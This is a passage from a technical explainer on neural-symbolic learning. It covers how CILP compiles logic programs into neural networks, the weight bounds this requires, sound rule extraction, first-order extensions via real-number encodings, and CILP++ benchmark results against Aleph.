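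Another reply is to discard the network and use the extracted tree as the classifier. The objection then no longer applies, because the tree's fidelity to the network doesn't matter. This suits the compile-train-extract cycle, and TREPAN's accuracy figures suggest that a network can be useful for training a tree. But it also accepts Rudin's main recommendation, which is to use an interpretable model. It is a good choice only if the tree is accurate enough, and all four of Craven and Shavlik's trees were less accurate than their networks, by 1.4 to 3 percentage points.

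Rudin also argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate, particularly when the input features are meaningful. Results on the original promoter problem support her. Ortega's rules, in which the program learned only how many letters could be missing, were about as accurate as KBANN's networks and needed no extraction.

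## CILP: networks that compute the consequences of a logic program

Neither KBANN nor the extraction methods described so far come with firm guarantees. A compiled KBANN network can reject a conclusion even though every rule leading to it holds, and TREPAN only estimates from samples how often its tree agrees with the network. Steffen Hölldobler and Yvonne Kalinke began a more mathematical line of work in 1994. They treated a rule set as a logic program and proved that a small network of threshold units computes exactly what the program derives. Garcez and Zaverucha (1999), in *The connectionist inductive learning and logic programming system*, described a trainable version called CILP, often written C-IL2P. (Artur d'Avila Garcez publishes under both "Garcez" and "d'Avila Garcez".)

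### Deriving consequences one round at a time

A logic program is a set of if-then rules, possibly with negated conditions, that defines what is true. Its immediate-consequence operator, $T_P$, takes a set $I$ of statements assumed to be true and returns the conclusion of every rule whose conditions all hold in $I$:

$$T_P(I) = \{A : P \text{ has a rule } A \leftarrow L_1, \dots, L_n \text{ with every } L_i \text{ true in } I\}.$$

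A statement in $I$ survives the round only if some rule derives it again. This program has four rules, the first of which is a fact, meaning a rule without conditions:

```
A.
B :- A.
C :- A, not B.
D :- C.
```

Starting from the empty set, the operator gives:

| Round | True before | True after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | A |
| 2 | A | A, B, C |
| 3 | A, B, C | A, B, D |
| 4 | A, B, D | A, B |
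| 5 | A, B | A, B |

In round 2, C follows because B is not yet true. By round 3, B is true, so C no longer follows, but D has just been derived from C and lasts one round longer. From round 4 on, nothing changes. A set that the operator returns unchanged is a fixed point, and {A, B} is the only one for this program.

In logic, a "model" of a program is any set of true statements that breaks no rule, meaning that no rule has true conditions and a false conclusion. {A, B, D} is a model of this program, although nothing in the program justifies D. *Logic Programs and Connectionist Networks* (Hitzler, Hölldobler and Seda, 2004) explains that the fixed points of $T_P$ are the supported models, in which every true statement is the conclusion of a rule whose conditions hold, so {A, B, D} is not a fixed point.

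Support can be circular, however. The program `A :- A` has two fixed points, the empty set and {A}, and in {A}, A is true only because A is true. Stable models, which Gelfond and Lifschitz introduced in 1988, rule this out. The test for stability deletes every rule with a negated condition that is false in the set, then deletes the negated conditions from the remaining rules. The set is stable if applying these rules repeatedly, starting from the empty set, derives exactly that set. `A :- A` has no negated conditions to delete and derives nothing from the empty set, so only the empty set is stable.

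Some programs have several stable models, and others have none. The pair `A :- not B` and `B :- not A` has two, {A} and {B}. The rule `A :- not A` has no fixed point, because the operator adds A when it is absent and removes it when it is present.

### Why the network needs a hidden layer

A network that computes $T_P$ needs an input unit for each statement's value before the round and an output unit for its value afterwards. The simplest design would connect inputs directly to outputs. This fails for exclusive-or, the textbook example of what one layer of weights cannot compute, but writing exclusive-or as a program requires negation. Hitzler and colleagues give a stronger result, in which the design fails for a program without any negation:

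```
A :- B.
A :- C, D.
A :- E, F.
```

Suppose a single threshold unit for A did compute this, becoming active whenever its weighted sum reaches a threshold $\theta$. Set the inputs for A and B to false and consider four cases. C and D together must activate the unit, and so must E and F. C and E together must not, and neither must D and F:

$$\begin{aligned} w_C + w_D &\ge \theta, & w_E + w_F &\ge \theta, \\ w_C + w_E &< \theta, & w_D + w_F &< \theta. \end{aligned}$$

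Adding the two inequalities in the first line shows that the four weights total at least $2\theta$. Adding the two in the second line shows that the same four weights total less than $2\theta$. No choice of weights satisfies both, so no network without a hidden layer computes $T_P$ for this program.

This argument does not use the rule `A :- B`. The published proof does use it, and replaces the weights of all five conditions with their average on the grounds that rule order does not matter. That step is invalid because B alone establishes A but C alone does not, so B and C are not interchangeable. The theorem is still correct. KBANN's designers ran into the same problem with seven conditions and also solved it by giving each rule its own unit.

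### One hidden unit per rule

Hölldobler and Kalinke's construction, as Hitzler and colleagues present it, works for every propositional program:

1. Create an input unit and an output unit for each statement. Every output unit has a threshold of 0.5.
2. Create a hidden unit for each rule and connect it to the output unit for the rule's conclusion with weight 1.
3. Connect the input units for the rule's conditions to the hidden unit, with weight 1 for a positive condition and −1 for a negated one.
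4. Set the hidden unit's threshold to $l - 0.5$, where $l$ is the number of positive conditions.

The hidden unit's sum reaches the threshold only if all $l$ positive conditions are true and no negated one is. The output unit becomes active if at least one of its rules does. A fact has no conditions, so its hidden unit has a threshold of −0.5 and is always active. The four-rule program above needs four inputs, four hidden units and four outputs:

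| Rule | Incoming weights | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| `A.` | none | −0.5 |
| `B :- A.` | A: 1 | 0.5 |
| `C :- A, not B.` | A: 1, B: −1 | 0.5 |
| `D :- C.` | C: 1 | 0.5 |

A KBANN network is as deep as the longest chain of rules and cannot contain loops. Hölldobler and Kalinke's network always has three layers, and each pass performs one round of derivation in two time steps, however many rules there are.

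CILP connects each output unit back to the input unit for the same statement with a weight of 1, so the network applies $T_P$ repeatedly. The network behaves exactly as the program does, including any failure to settle. It switches between two states forever when the program is `A :- not A`, and stays in its starting state when the program is `A :- A`.

### When the network settles

Hitzler and colleagues call a program strongly determined if there is a way to measure the distance between sets of statements such that applying $T_P$ to any two sets shrinks the distance between them by at least a fixed factor. (The measure must also be complete, a technical condition that always holds when there are finitely many statements.) Banach's contraction theorem then implies that $T_P$ has exactly one fixed point and that applying it repeatedly leads there from any starting set. The network therefore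 settles on the program's unique supported model whatever its initial input.

Acyclic programs show why this works. A program is acyclic if we can assign each statement a level so that every condition has a lower level than the conclusion it supports. In the four-rule program, A can have level 0, B level 1, C level 2 and D level 3. We define the distance between two sets as $2^{-k}$, where $k$ is the lowest level at which they disagree. A statement's new value depends only on statements at lower levels, so after one round the two sets also agree at level $k$, and their distance has at least halved. Four rounds are always enough for this program, and the example in the table above needed all four.

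A program with a loop can also be strongly determined. In `A :- B, C` and `B :- A`, A and B depend on each other, but no rule derives C. Even if the network starts with all three true, C becomes false after one round, A after two and B after three. The converse of the guarantee also holds, so if the network reaches the same final state from every starting point, the program must be strongly determined.

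Longer chains of rules take more rounds to compute. Each round takes two time steps through the layers and one for the feedback, and Hitzler and colleagues put the worst case for a program with $n$ rules and no negation at $3n$ steps. A chain of 100 rules in which each depends on the one before therefore takes about 300 steps, while 50 facts with one further rule depending on each take only five. A better network design is unlikely to avoid this, because deriving the consequences of such rules is P-complete, and computer scientists doubt that parallel processing can dramatically speed up every case of a P-complete problem.

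### From threshold units to trainable ones

Threshold units cannot learn by backpropagation, so CILP replaces them with smooth ones. *Applying the Connectionist Inductive Learning and Logic Programming System to Power System Diagnosis* (d'Avila Garcez, Zaverucha and da Silva, 1997), an early description of CILP, still represented false as 0 and true as 1, and its thresholds were the same as KBANN's biases. It differed from KBANN by including feedback and a theorem that the network computes $T_P$ for some positive weight $W$.

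The later version represents false as −1. Its hidden and output units use the function

$$h(x) = \frac{2}{1 + e^{-\beta x}} - 1,$$

which runs from −1 to 1 and whose steepness depends on $\beta$. d'Avila Garcez, Lamb and Gabbay (2009), in *Neural-Symbolic Cognitive Reasoning*, give the reason for the change. Backpropagation multiplies each weight's correction by the activation coming through the connection. If false is 0, a false condition leaves its weight unchanged, and the network learns nothing from it. In the promoter problem, three of the four input units at every position are false, so each example would correct only a quarter of the weights from the inputs.

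Smooth units never reach −1 or 1, so CILP sets a bound, $A_{min}$, between 0 and 1. An activation above $A_{min}$ counts as true, one below $-A_{min}$ counts as false, and anything between them is unknown. The weights have to be large enough that a unit whose inputs are all either true or false never produces an unknown output.

França, Zaverucha and d'Avila Garcez (2013), in *Fast Relational Learning using Bottom Clause Propositionalization with Artificial Neural Networks*, give the formulas, which follow from the worst cases. Consider a rule with $k$ conditions, all with weight $W$. (A negated condition has weight $-W$, so it also contributes positively when it is satisfied.) If all the conditions hold, but only just, the sum is $kA_{min}W$. If one barely fails and the others hold perfectly, the sum is $(k-1)W - A_{min}W$. Placing the threshold halfway between these two sums gives

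$$\theta_{rule} = \frac{(1+A_{min})(k-1)}{2}\,W.$$

For a conclusion with $\mu$ rules, the two worst cases are one rule that barely holds while the others fail completely, and $\mu$ rules that all barely fail. The midpoint is

$$\theta_{conclusion} = \frac{(1+A_{min})(1-\mu)}{2}\,W.$$

The distance from the midpoint to either case must be enough to push the unit's output past $A_{min}$. Solving for $W$, with $m$ as the larger of the longest rule's number of conditions and the largest number of rules for one conclusion, gives

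$$W \ge \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\ln(1+A_{min}) - \ln(1-A_{min})}{m(A_{min}-1) + A_{min} + 1}.$$

The denominator is positive only if $A_{min} > \frac{m-1}{m+1}$. This derivation matches the formulas of França and colleagues except for a sign. They call the two threshold quantities biases and add them to the weighted sum, but the network is correct only if they are subtracted. If the threshold were added, the hidden unit for a rule with three conditions would be strongly active even when one condition was false.

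### A program translated with numbers

The early description of CILP uses this program:

```
A :- B, C, not D.
A :- E, F.
B.
```

The longest rule has three conditions and no conclusion has more than two rules, so $m = 3$ and $A_{min}$ must exceed 0.5. With $A_{min} = 0.6$ and $\beta = 1$, the numerator is $2\ln 4 \approx 2.77$ and the denominator is 0.4, so $W$ must be at least about 6.93. At that value the thresholds are:

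| Unit | Threshold | Value |
|---|---|---|
| hidden, `A :- B, C, not D` | $1.6W$ | 11.09 |
| hidden, `A :- E, F` | $0.8W$ | 5.55 |
| hidden, `B.` | $-0.8W$ | −5.55 |
| output, A | $-0.8W$ | −5.55 |
| output, B | 0 | 0 |

Statements that no rule concludes, such as C, have no output unit in CILP, so they keep whatever value the user gives them. Suppose C is true, D, E and F are false, and the input for B starts as false. In the first round, the fact makes output B 0.998, while output A is −0.999 because B was still false at the input. The feedback connection then carries B's new value to its input, and in the second round output A rises to 0.992, after which nothing important changes.

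The bound matters when activations are weaker. If all three conditions of the first rule have activation 0.6, its hidden unit receives $1.8W - 1.6W = 0.2W$ and outputs exactly 0.6. If one condition has activation −0.6 and the other two have activation 1, the hidden unit outputs exactly −0.6. True and false therefore remain distinct through any number of rounds, whereas in KBANN the activation along a satisfied chain of rules weakens with each level.

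The network can produce wrong outputs before it settles on the correct final state. França and colleagues illustrate the feedback with the rules `A :- B, C`, `B :- C, not D, E` and `D :- E`. They set C and E to true and D to false, and explain that the first round activates B and the second activates A. But the first round also activates D, because E is true. D then switches off B in the second round, which switches off A in the third, and the network settles with both A and B false. A user who read the output after two rounds would wrongly conclude that A is true.

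### The price of large weights

The requirement on $W$ conflicts with training, because large weights slow learning here just as they do in KBANN. Much of the problem depends on the choice of $A_{min}$. For the program above, the smallest permitted weights are:

| $A_{min}$ | Smallest $W$ |
|---|---|
| 0.51 | 56.3 |
| 0.60 | 6.93 |
| 0.70 | 4.34 |
| 0.85 | 3.59 |
| 0.95 | 4.07 |

Raising $A_{min}$ from 0.6 to 0.85 roughly halves the weight. When all three conditions of the first rule hold perfectly, the smaller weight makes the slope of the rule's hidden unit about 250 times larger, so the unit can learn much faster.

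Even the smallest weight CILP permits for the promoter rules is larger than KBANN's. The longest rule specifies 17 letters, so $A_{min}$ would have to exceed 0.889, and the weight would have to be at least about 5.6. CILP's inputs run from −1 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1, so a weight of $W$ has the same effect as $2W$ in KBANN. A weight of 5.6 therefore corresponds to about 11 in KBANN, which normally uses 4. Because CILP uses one weight for the whole network, a single long rule raises the weights of all the short ones.

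França and colleagues found in practice that the initial weights could be so large that the network did not train properly. For CILP++, a later extension of CILP, they therefore divided all weights and thresholds by the largest weight and by the square root of the number of units in the layer below. This makes training possible but removes the guarantee. In the example above, which has five inputs, the weights into the hidden layer would shrink to 0.45. The unit for the first rule would then output only 0.30, which counts as unknown, even with all its conditions perfectly satisfied.

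### What training changes

Before training, CILP adds the missing connections with weights near zero, and the user can add hidden units. The feedback connections keep their weight of 1 throughout. d'Avila Garcez, Lamb and Gabbay explain that the units receiving feedback count as ordinary inputs during training, so standard backpropagation works.

This simplicity makes chains of rules harder to correct through training. Suppose the network wrongly rejects a promoter because its rule for contact is too strict. In KBANN, backpropagation carries the error from the promoter output back through the layers to the contact unit and below. In CILP, contact is an output of one round and an input to the next, and backpropagation stops at the inputs. The error can change the weights of the promoter rule but not those of the contact rule, unless the examples also give the correct value for contact.

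The trained network no longer computes the original program, but d'Avila Garcez and colleagues also state a theorem that every three-layer network of this kind computes $T_{P'}$ for some program $P'$. This is a fairly weak result, because as long as each output is clearly true or false, one can write such a program by listing every combination of inputs that activates each output. With 20 inputs, this could take up to about a million rules per output. Training also doesn't ensure that $P'$ is strongly determined, so a network that settled reliably before training may afterwards oscillate, or settle in different states depending on where it starts.

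### Results on the DNA problems

CILP's developers tested it on promoter recognition and splice junctions, the two problems that Towell and Shavlik used for KBANN. *Experiments on Theory Refinement*, a chapter in *Neural-Symbolic Learning Systems*, reports that CILP did at least as well as KBANN and standard backpropagation on the test sequences and considerably better on the training sequences.

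The difference in training results is clearer but less important. d'Avila Garcez and colleagues define training-set performance as the average share of training examples that a system classifies correctly over a fixed number of passes through the data. A high score can therefore result from learning the examples quickly, which does not mean that the network will do better on new sequences.

A later run casts some doubt on the test result. França and colleagues, who include both of CILP's original designers, repeated the promoter experiment with leave-one-out testing to check that CILP++ was as good as CILP. CILP classified 92.48% of the sequences correctly and CILP++ 92.41%, and each experiment took a little over five minutes.

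CILP's accuracy of 92.48% means about eight errors in 106 sequences. In the 1990 results, standard backpropagation also made eight errors and KBANN made four. The comparison is rough, because Towell and Shavlik's averaging and error counting lowered KBANN's total, and a difference of four sequences is small. Still, these figures are not evidence that CILP classifies promoters better than KBANN.

An exact translation is unlikely to have made much difference on this problem, because the promoter rules are too strict and training has to loosen them. Exactness matters more when the rules are reliable and the user wants to chain them.

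### Extracting rules that hold for every input

Garcez, Broda and Gabbay (2001), in *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks*, designed an extraction method for networks like CILP's and proved that it is sound. Soundness means that for every possible input that meets an extracted rule's conditions, the network gives the rule's conclusion. A sound rule can still be wrong about DNA if the network is wrong. Completeness means that the extracted rules cover every case in which the network gives the conclusion. Rules with both properties have a fidelity of 100%.

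The method is simplest for what Garcez and colleagues call regular networks, which França and colleagues describe as networks where no unit has both positive and negative outgoing connections. If the connections from the hidden units to the output are also positive, as they are in a newly compiled CILP network, each input can push the output in only one direction. An input D that pushes the output down can be renamed "not D", so that making any condition true can never lower the output.

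This puts the possible inputs in a partial order. Consider an output A that depends on three such conditions, B, C and D. An exhaustive search would run the network on all eight combinations, but the order makes some of them unnecessary:

| True conditions | Network's answer for A | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| none | false | |
| B | false | |
| C | true | true for every combination that includes C |
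| D | false | |
| B, D | true | |

Five runs are enough to determine all eight cases, and they give two rules, `A :- C` and `A :- B, D`. The method uses pruning rules of this kind to reduce the search and other rules to simplify the extracted rules. Garcez and colleagues prove that the extracted rules are sound and complete for regular networks.

The order also lets us check a proposed rule by running the network once, with the rule's conditions set to true and every other input set to its least favourable value. If the conclusion follows in that run, it follows for every input that meets the conditions. This is consistent with Wurm's proof that checking rules is hard in general, because the hard networks in that proof are not limited to inputs that push in one direction.

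Finding all the rules can still take a lot of computation. With 20 inputs, even a regular network can need up to 184,756 rules. This happens when any ten true conditions are enough and no nine are. An M-of-N rule would express this in one line, but the search still has to establish that no smaller or different combination works. Promoter networks have 228 inputs, so their worst case is far larger.

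Few trained networks are likely to be regular. CILP's additional connections start with small random weights, so one input can easily have a large positive connection to one hidden unit and a tiny negative connection to another. For these networks, Garcez and colleagues use a decompositional method, which extracts rules from the subnetwork around each hidden or output unit and then combines them. Each of these subnetworks is always regular, because each input has only one connection to the unit.

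The combination preserves soundness but not completeness, as D'Avila Garcez, Broda and Gabbay (1998) acknowledge in an earlier technical report, *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks*. For example, suppose an output unit has connections of weight 5 from two hidden units and a threshold of 4, with $\beta = 1$ and $A_{min} = 0.6$. If both hidden units are true, even at the minimum of 0.6, the output is at least 0.76, so a rule that requires both is sound. But after training, some input might put the first hidden unit at 0.4 and the second at 0.99. The output is then 0.90, which counts as true, but the rule does not apply because the first hidden unit counts as unknown. A rule that requires only the second hidden unit would cover this case but would be unsound, because the output is false whenever the first hidden unit is false.

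Such gaps can make a logic program reach wrong conclusions as well as miss correct ones, because it treats whatever it cannot derive as false. Suppose the network makes A true for some input, but the extracted rules fail to derive A. If another extracted rule is `G :- not A`, the program concludes G. The network may not, because it carries A into its next round as true. The program can therefore differ from the network even when each rule is sound for a single round.

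How much this matters depends on how many cases the rules miss. Garcez and colleagues tested the method on standard examples and real applications and report that it can achieve very high fidelity. Soundness alone would not ensure high fidelity, since an empty set of rules is also sound.

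## The limit to propositional rules and attempts at first-order logic

KBANN and CILP give every statement its own unit, so they can compile only propositional rules, which have no variables. Before either system existed, John McCarthy (1987) wrote in *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism* that the neural networks he had seen suffered from a "unary or even propositional fixation". By "unary" he meant that their inputs describe one object at a time and never a relation between objects. The piece appeared in 1988 as a commentary on Smolensky's *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), which argued that the numerical activity of many small units explains thought better than symbolic rules, which describe the result only approximately.

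McCarthy's example was a network, partly Smolensky's work, that classified rooms by features such as whether they contain a stove. He asked how it could learn that the butler's pantry is the room between the kitchen and the dining room, which a list of the pantry's own features cannot express. He thought one might have to replace the network with an entirely new one. He called the missing property elaboration tolerance, the ability to extend a representation to cover something new. He also pointed to NETtalk, a network that learned to read English aloud by adjusting 20,000 weights. A person who hears once that Q in Chinese names sounds like "ch" can use the fact immediately, without adjusting thousands of connections.

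Smolensky did not claim that networks could already do such things. He replied to his critics that the power of connectionism was "at this point, essentially completely unknown", and that one early model's failures did not prove that later models would fail. In *Notes on Proper Treatment of Connectionism (PTC)* (1988), McCarthy objected that Smolensky's answer did not cover words whose pronunciation depends on context, and that connectionism dealt with only one kind of brittleness. In 2004, Hitzler and colleagues wrote that not much had changed. They classed even SHRUTI, a network designed for reasoning about relations, as propositional because it works with a fixed, finite set of objects.

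### The cost of grounding

First-order logic can state the pantry rule in one line:

```
pantry(X) :- adjoins(X, Y), kitchen(Y), adjoins(X, Z), dining-room(Z).
```

The obvious way to compile it is grounding, which replaces the variables with every possible combination of objects to produce ordinary propositional rules called ground instances. The network then has one input for every pair of rooms that might adjoin and two for every room, one for whether it is a kitchen and one for whether it is a dining room. This also answers McCarthy's question about what the inputs would be. A house with ten rooms needs 120 inputs and 1,000 ground instances, which is manageable. A building with 1,000 rooms needs about a million inputs and a billion ground instances, and CILP would give each instance its own hidden unit.

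KBANN's logistic units would also give wrong answers at this scale. Any of a million ground instances, one for each choice of Y and Z, can establish that a particular room is a pantry. With KBANN's usual weight of 4, a unit with none of its four conditions met outputs about 0.0000008 instead of 0. A million of these outputs add up to 0.83, which makes the OR unit above them output 0.79. The network would therefore classify every room as a pantry, even in a building without a kitchen. CILP's formula prevents this by requiring larger weights, at least about 17.7 in this case, but units with such weights barely learn.

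A compiler can often leave out most of the instances. If each room adjoins at most five others and the layout never changes, no more than 25,000 instances can apply. But the layout is then built into the network, so adding a door means compiling again. Training also adjusts each instance separately, so correcting the rule for room 12 doesn't correct it for room 13 unless the designer makes all the instances share their weights.

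Function symbols make grounding impossible to complete. Bader, Hitzler and colleagues (2007), in *A Fully Connectionist Model Generator for Covered First-Order Logic Programs*, use this small program, in which `s(X)` is the number after X:

```
even(0).
even(s(X)) :- odd(X).
odd(X) :- not even(X).
```

Since `s` can be applied repeatedly, the program refers to infinitely many numbers and has infinitely many ground instances. A network with one unit per statement would need infinitely many units.

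### A set of facts as a single number

In 1999 Hölldobler, Kalinke and Störr proposed avoiding this limit by using the infinitely many digits of a single real number to record the truth of infinitely many statements. The network then needs only one input unit and one output unit, and it has to compute a function from real numbers to real numbers.

The encoding starts by putting the ground statements (atoms) in a fixed order, here even(0), odd(0), even(1), odd(1) and so on. If atom $A$ has position $|A|$, the code for a set $I$ of true atoms is

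$$\iota(I) = \sum_{A \in I} 4^{-|A|}.$$

In base 4, this is a number whose digit at each position is 1 if the atom is true and 0 if it is false. Base 2 would not work, because 0.0111… and 0.1 are the same binary number but would stand for different sets. The immediate-consequence operator $T_P$ now becomes a function that turns one code into another. Starting from the empty set, it gives:

| Round | First six digits | Code |
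|---|---|---|
| start | 000000 | 0 |
| 1 | 110101 | 0.3167 |
| 2 | 101111 | 0.2708 |
| 3 | 100010 | 0.2510 |
| 4 | 100100 | 0.2539 |
| 5 | 100111 | 0.2551 |
| fixed point | 100110 | 0.2549 |

Each round settles one more digit. After round 1 only even(0) is certain to be right, and after round 5 the first five atoms are. The codes approach 0.2549, which represents the intended answer that 0, 2, 4 and so on are even and the other numbers are odd.

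A theorem by Funahashi then supplies the network. It concerns networks with one hidden layer of smooth units, which compute functions of the form

$$f(x) = \sum_j c_j\,\phi(w_j x - \theta_j),$$

where $\phi$ is a smooth step such as the logistic curve. For any continuous function on a closed interval and any error $\varepsilon$ above zero, some network of this form stays within $\varepsilon$ of the function everywhere on the interval. If the coded operator is continuous, a network can therefore approximate it as closely as one likes.

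### When the operator is continuous

Two codes are close when the sets they encode agree on a long run of early atoms. Continuity therefore means that each conclusion depends on only finitely many atoms. Hitzler and colleagues prove a version of this for a wide class of operators, including some for logics with more than two truth values. The 1999 result covered only acyclic programs in which each atom has its own level.

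The even/odd program passes easily, because each atom depends on at most one other. Any program passes if every variable in a rule's conditions also appears in its conclusion. Bader and colleagues call such programs covered. The pantry rule is not covered, since Y and Z appear only in its conditions. This does no harm in a finite building, but with infinitely many objects even a simple rule of this type can fail:

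```
has-neighbour(X) :- adjoins(X, Y).
```

Suppose the only true atom is that room 1 adjoins room $n$. As $n$ grows, this atom moves further down the order and the code approaches 0, the code for the empty set. For every $n$, the rule implies that room 1 has a neighbour, but it implies nothing when the set is empty. The function therefore jumps at 0, and no continuous network can approximate it closely both at 0 and near 0.

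Hitzler and colleagues also tried a weaker theorem that does not require continuity. It guarantees a good approximation except on a set of numbers with a small total length. But the codes have a total length of zero, so the network could be wrong on all of them. They call the result "somewhat unsatisfactory" and fix the problem only partly. They show that if a set has finitely many true atoms or finitely many false ones, some number close to its code produces nearly the right output.

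### What the theorem leaves open

Funahashi's theorem guarantees that a suitable network exists, but it does not give the number of hidden units or a way to calculate the weights from the rules. Hitzler and colleagues name this as the main open question, followed by how to train such a network and how to extract first-order rules from it afterwards.

Feeding the output back into the input raises another difficulty, because errors can grow from round to round. If the function never stretches the distance between two inputs by more than a factor $\lambda$, the error after $n$ rounds is at most

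$$\varepsilon\,\frac{1-\lambda^n}{1-\lambda}.$$

Hitzler and colleagues argue that a continuous function on a closed interval always has such a factor, but the square root is continuous from 0 to 1 and has none, because it is infinitely steep at 0. Their broader conclusion still holds, because for a fixed number of rounds, a sufficiently accurate network stays close to the program. However, the formula gives a usable bound only when $\lambda$ exists.

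It does exist for acyclic programs in which every atom has its own level, but the choice of base matters. If two sets first differ at digit $n$, their codes in base $b$ differ by at least $b^{-n}\frac{b-2}{b-1}$. After one round the sets also agree on digit $n$, so their codes differ by at most $b^{-n}\frac{1}{b-1}$. Dividing the second bound by the first gives $\lambda = \frac{1}{b-2}$. In base 4, $\lambda$ is ½ and the error never exceeds $2\varepsilon$, however long the network runs. In base 3, $\lambda$ is 1, which doesn't guarantee any such limit on the error.

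The more serious problem is precision. Each base-4 digit takes two bits, so a 32-bit number holds 16 atoms, as Bader and colleagues point out. A double-precision number, with 53 bits of precision, holds about 26, enough to cover the numbers from 0 to 12 in the even/odd program. The network's error reduces the number of readable atoms much further. To read the first $l$ atoms reliably, the output must be within $\frac{1}{3}\cdot 4^{-l}$ of the correct code. With an error of 0.001, which would be excellent in most uses of neural networks, only the first four can be read reliably.

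### A network constructed from the rules

Bader and colleagues solved both problems, at least in principle. To gain precision, they spread the atoms over several numbers instead of one. With two numbers, for example, the first can hold the even atoms and the second the odd atoms, and the intended answer becomes the point (0.2667, 0.0667). More numbers make room for as many atoms as the user needs. If each atom has its own number, the result is CILP's input layer again.

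They also gave an explicit construction for covered programs:

1. Choose an acceptable error $\varepsilon$ and calculate how many digits have to be right.
2. Find a finite set of ground instances that gives the same results as the whole program for those digits.
3. Divide the possible codes into small cells, so that all the codes in one cell agree on the digits that matter.
4. Give each cell a hidden unit positioned at its centre. The unit's outgoing weights are the correct output for that cell.
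5. For any input, let only the unit responsible for that cell respond.

The network works as a lookup table, and each added atom doubles the number of hidden units. Two atoms need four units, and 26 need about 67 million. Grounding the same part of the even/odd program gives 26 rules, for which Hölldobler and Kalinke's propositional network would need only 26 hidden units. Seda and Lane took this simpler approach in 2005, grounding a finite part of the program and compiling it directly.

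Training can keep the table smaller. It moves the responding unit's output towards the correct answer, adds units where errors accumulate and removes those that contribute little. Bader and colleagues tested this only on the even/odd program and describe the experiments as preliminary. In one, they compiled an incorrect version of the program, in which a number is odd if it is even, and trained the network on examples from the correct version. The error fell and the network grew with lenient rules for keeping units, while the network shrank and the error rose with strict ones.

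The other tests went better. After Bader and colleagues deleted a third of the hidden units, the error briefly rose just above the target before further training brought it down. They also trained a network from scratch, connected its outputs back to its inputs and started it from five random points. It settled near the correct answer from all five within six rounds.

These results show that the method works on one three-rule program. Because each unit stores the answer for one region of codes, no part of the network represents the general rule that the number after an odd number is even. Bader and colleagues wanted to extract first-order rules after training, but every extraction method they knew of was propositional, so they stopped after compiling and training.

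### CILP++: turning relations into features

França and colleagues' system, CILP++, rewrites each example as statements about variables so that an ordinary propositional network can learn from it.

Their illustration concerns mothers-in-law. The known facts are that Mom1 is the mother of Daughter1, Daughter1 is the wife of Husband1, and Daughter2 is the wife of Husband2. Mom1 is the mother-in-law of Husband1 (a positive example), and Daughter1 is not the mother-in-law of Husband2 (a negative one). For each example, the program gathers all the facts it can reach from the people involved and replaces the people with variables. This gives the most specific clause, or bottom clause:

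```
positive:  motherInLaw(A,B) :- mother(A,C), wife(C,B).
negative:  not motherInLaw(A,B) :- wife(A,C).
```

The three different conditions become three input features, `mother(A,C)`, `wife(C,B)` and `wife(A,C)`. The positive example is then (1, 1, 0) and the negative one is (0, 0, 1). No input refers to a particular person, so the network can classify families that were not in its training data and its size does not depend on the number of people, neither of which is true with grounding.

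The conversion also loses information. If a woman has two daughters, the married one may be labelled either C or D. `wife(C,B)` and `wife(D,B)` are separate features, so the network has to learn the same idea twice. Bottom clauses can also be infinitely long, so CILP++ limits how many steps it follows from one fact to the next and leaves out anything further away.

França and colleagues compared CILP++ with Aleph, which searches for first-order rules directly. Their seven data sets cover molecules that may cause mutations, positions in a chess endgame (KRK), people in a university department (UW-CSE) and four properties of possible Alzheimer's drugs. The table gives accuracy in per cent and total running time in minutes. "Commoner answer" is the accuracy of giving every example the more common label.

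| Data set | Commoner answer | Aleph | CILP++, compiled start | CILP++, random start | Time: Aleph | Time: CILP++, compiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenesis | 66.5 | 80.9 | 91.7 | 89.2 | 8 | 11 |
| KRK | 65.8 | 99.6 | 98.3 | 98.4 | 11 | 5 |
| UW-CSE | 66.7 | 84.9 | 66.2 | 70.0 | 46 | 9 |
| Alzheimer's: amine | 50.0 | 78.7 | 79.0 | 77.1 | 91 | 84 |
| Alzheimer's: acetyl | 50.0 | 69.5 | 63.6 | 63.3 | 486 | 260 |
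| Alzheimer's: memory | 50.0 | 68.6 | 60.4 | 59.8 | 228 | 102 |
| Alzheimer's: toxic | 50.0 | 80.5 | 79.9 | 81.7 | 362 | 185 |

França and colleagues describe the accuracy of CILP++ as comparable to Aleph's, which is generous, since Aleph was significantly more accurate on four data sets and significantly less accurate on one. CILP++ was faster on six of the seven data sets, often taking about half the time. Stopping the training early made it faster still. In one configuration, it took 26 minutes on the acetyl data, compared with eight hours for Aleph. However, stopping early also left it less accurate than Aleph on every data set except mutagenesis.

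The bottom clauses for UW-CSE became so large that França and colleagues allowed only a single step from the original facts during conversion, which they say caused serious information loss. The compiled network did no better than answering "no" every time. They later obtained up to 93.6% by adding artificial positive examples and rebalancing the data, but Aleph cannot use such examples, so there is no comparison with Aleph.

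CILP++'s features were also compared with those of RSD, an older conversion method, on two data sets. With a neural network, CILP++'s features gave 89.2% accuracy on mutagenesis, against 67.6% for RSD's, and 98.4% on KRK, against 72.4%. With the decision-tree program C4.5, the two methods performed similarly. C4.5 reached 98.8% on KRK with CILP++'s features in two minutes, and its trees are readable without rule extraction.

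The experiments are a weak test of compiled knowledge. The "background knowledge" in the compiled networks consisted of bottom clauses made from a few positive training examples, not rules from experts, and each clause became a hidden unit. The networks with a random start had two hidden units and no compiled rules, yet both versions averaged about 77% over the seven data sets. França and colleagues note that the initial weights tend to fade during training. No conclusion served as a condition for another, so the networks had no feedback connections and the experiments did not test chains of first-order rules. Extraction remained future work.

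### Other routes in 2025 and 2026

More recent research mostly no longer encodes first-order rules in the initial weights. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025) distinguishes networks that encode a program's operator, as CILP does, from "soft" encodings, in which training pushes the network towards satisfying the rules. Most soft encodings use first-order logic, often a fuzzy version with degrees of truth. They don't require constructing a network from the rules, but the trained network may satisfy the rules only approximately.

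Extraction has advanced since 2007. *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* (2026) describes NeurRL, a network from 2025 that learns the immediate-consequence operator from examples. The weights into each hidden unit must add up to 1. After training, the program multiplies the layers' weight matrices, and each row of the result becomes a first-order rule containing the atoms whose values exceed a threshold. NeurRL performs the last two steps of the cycle but starts without expert rules.

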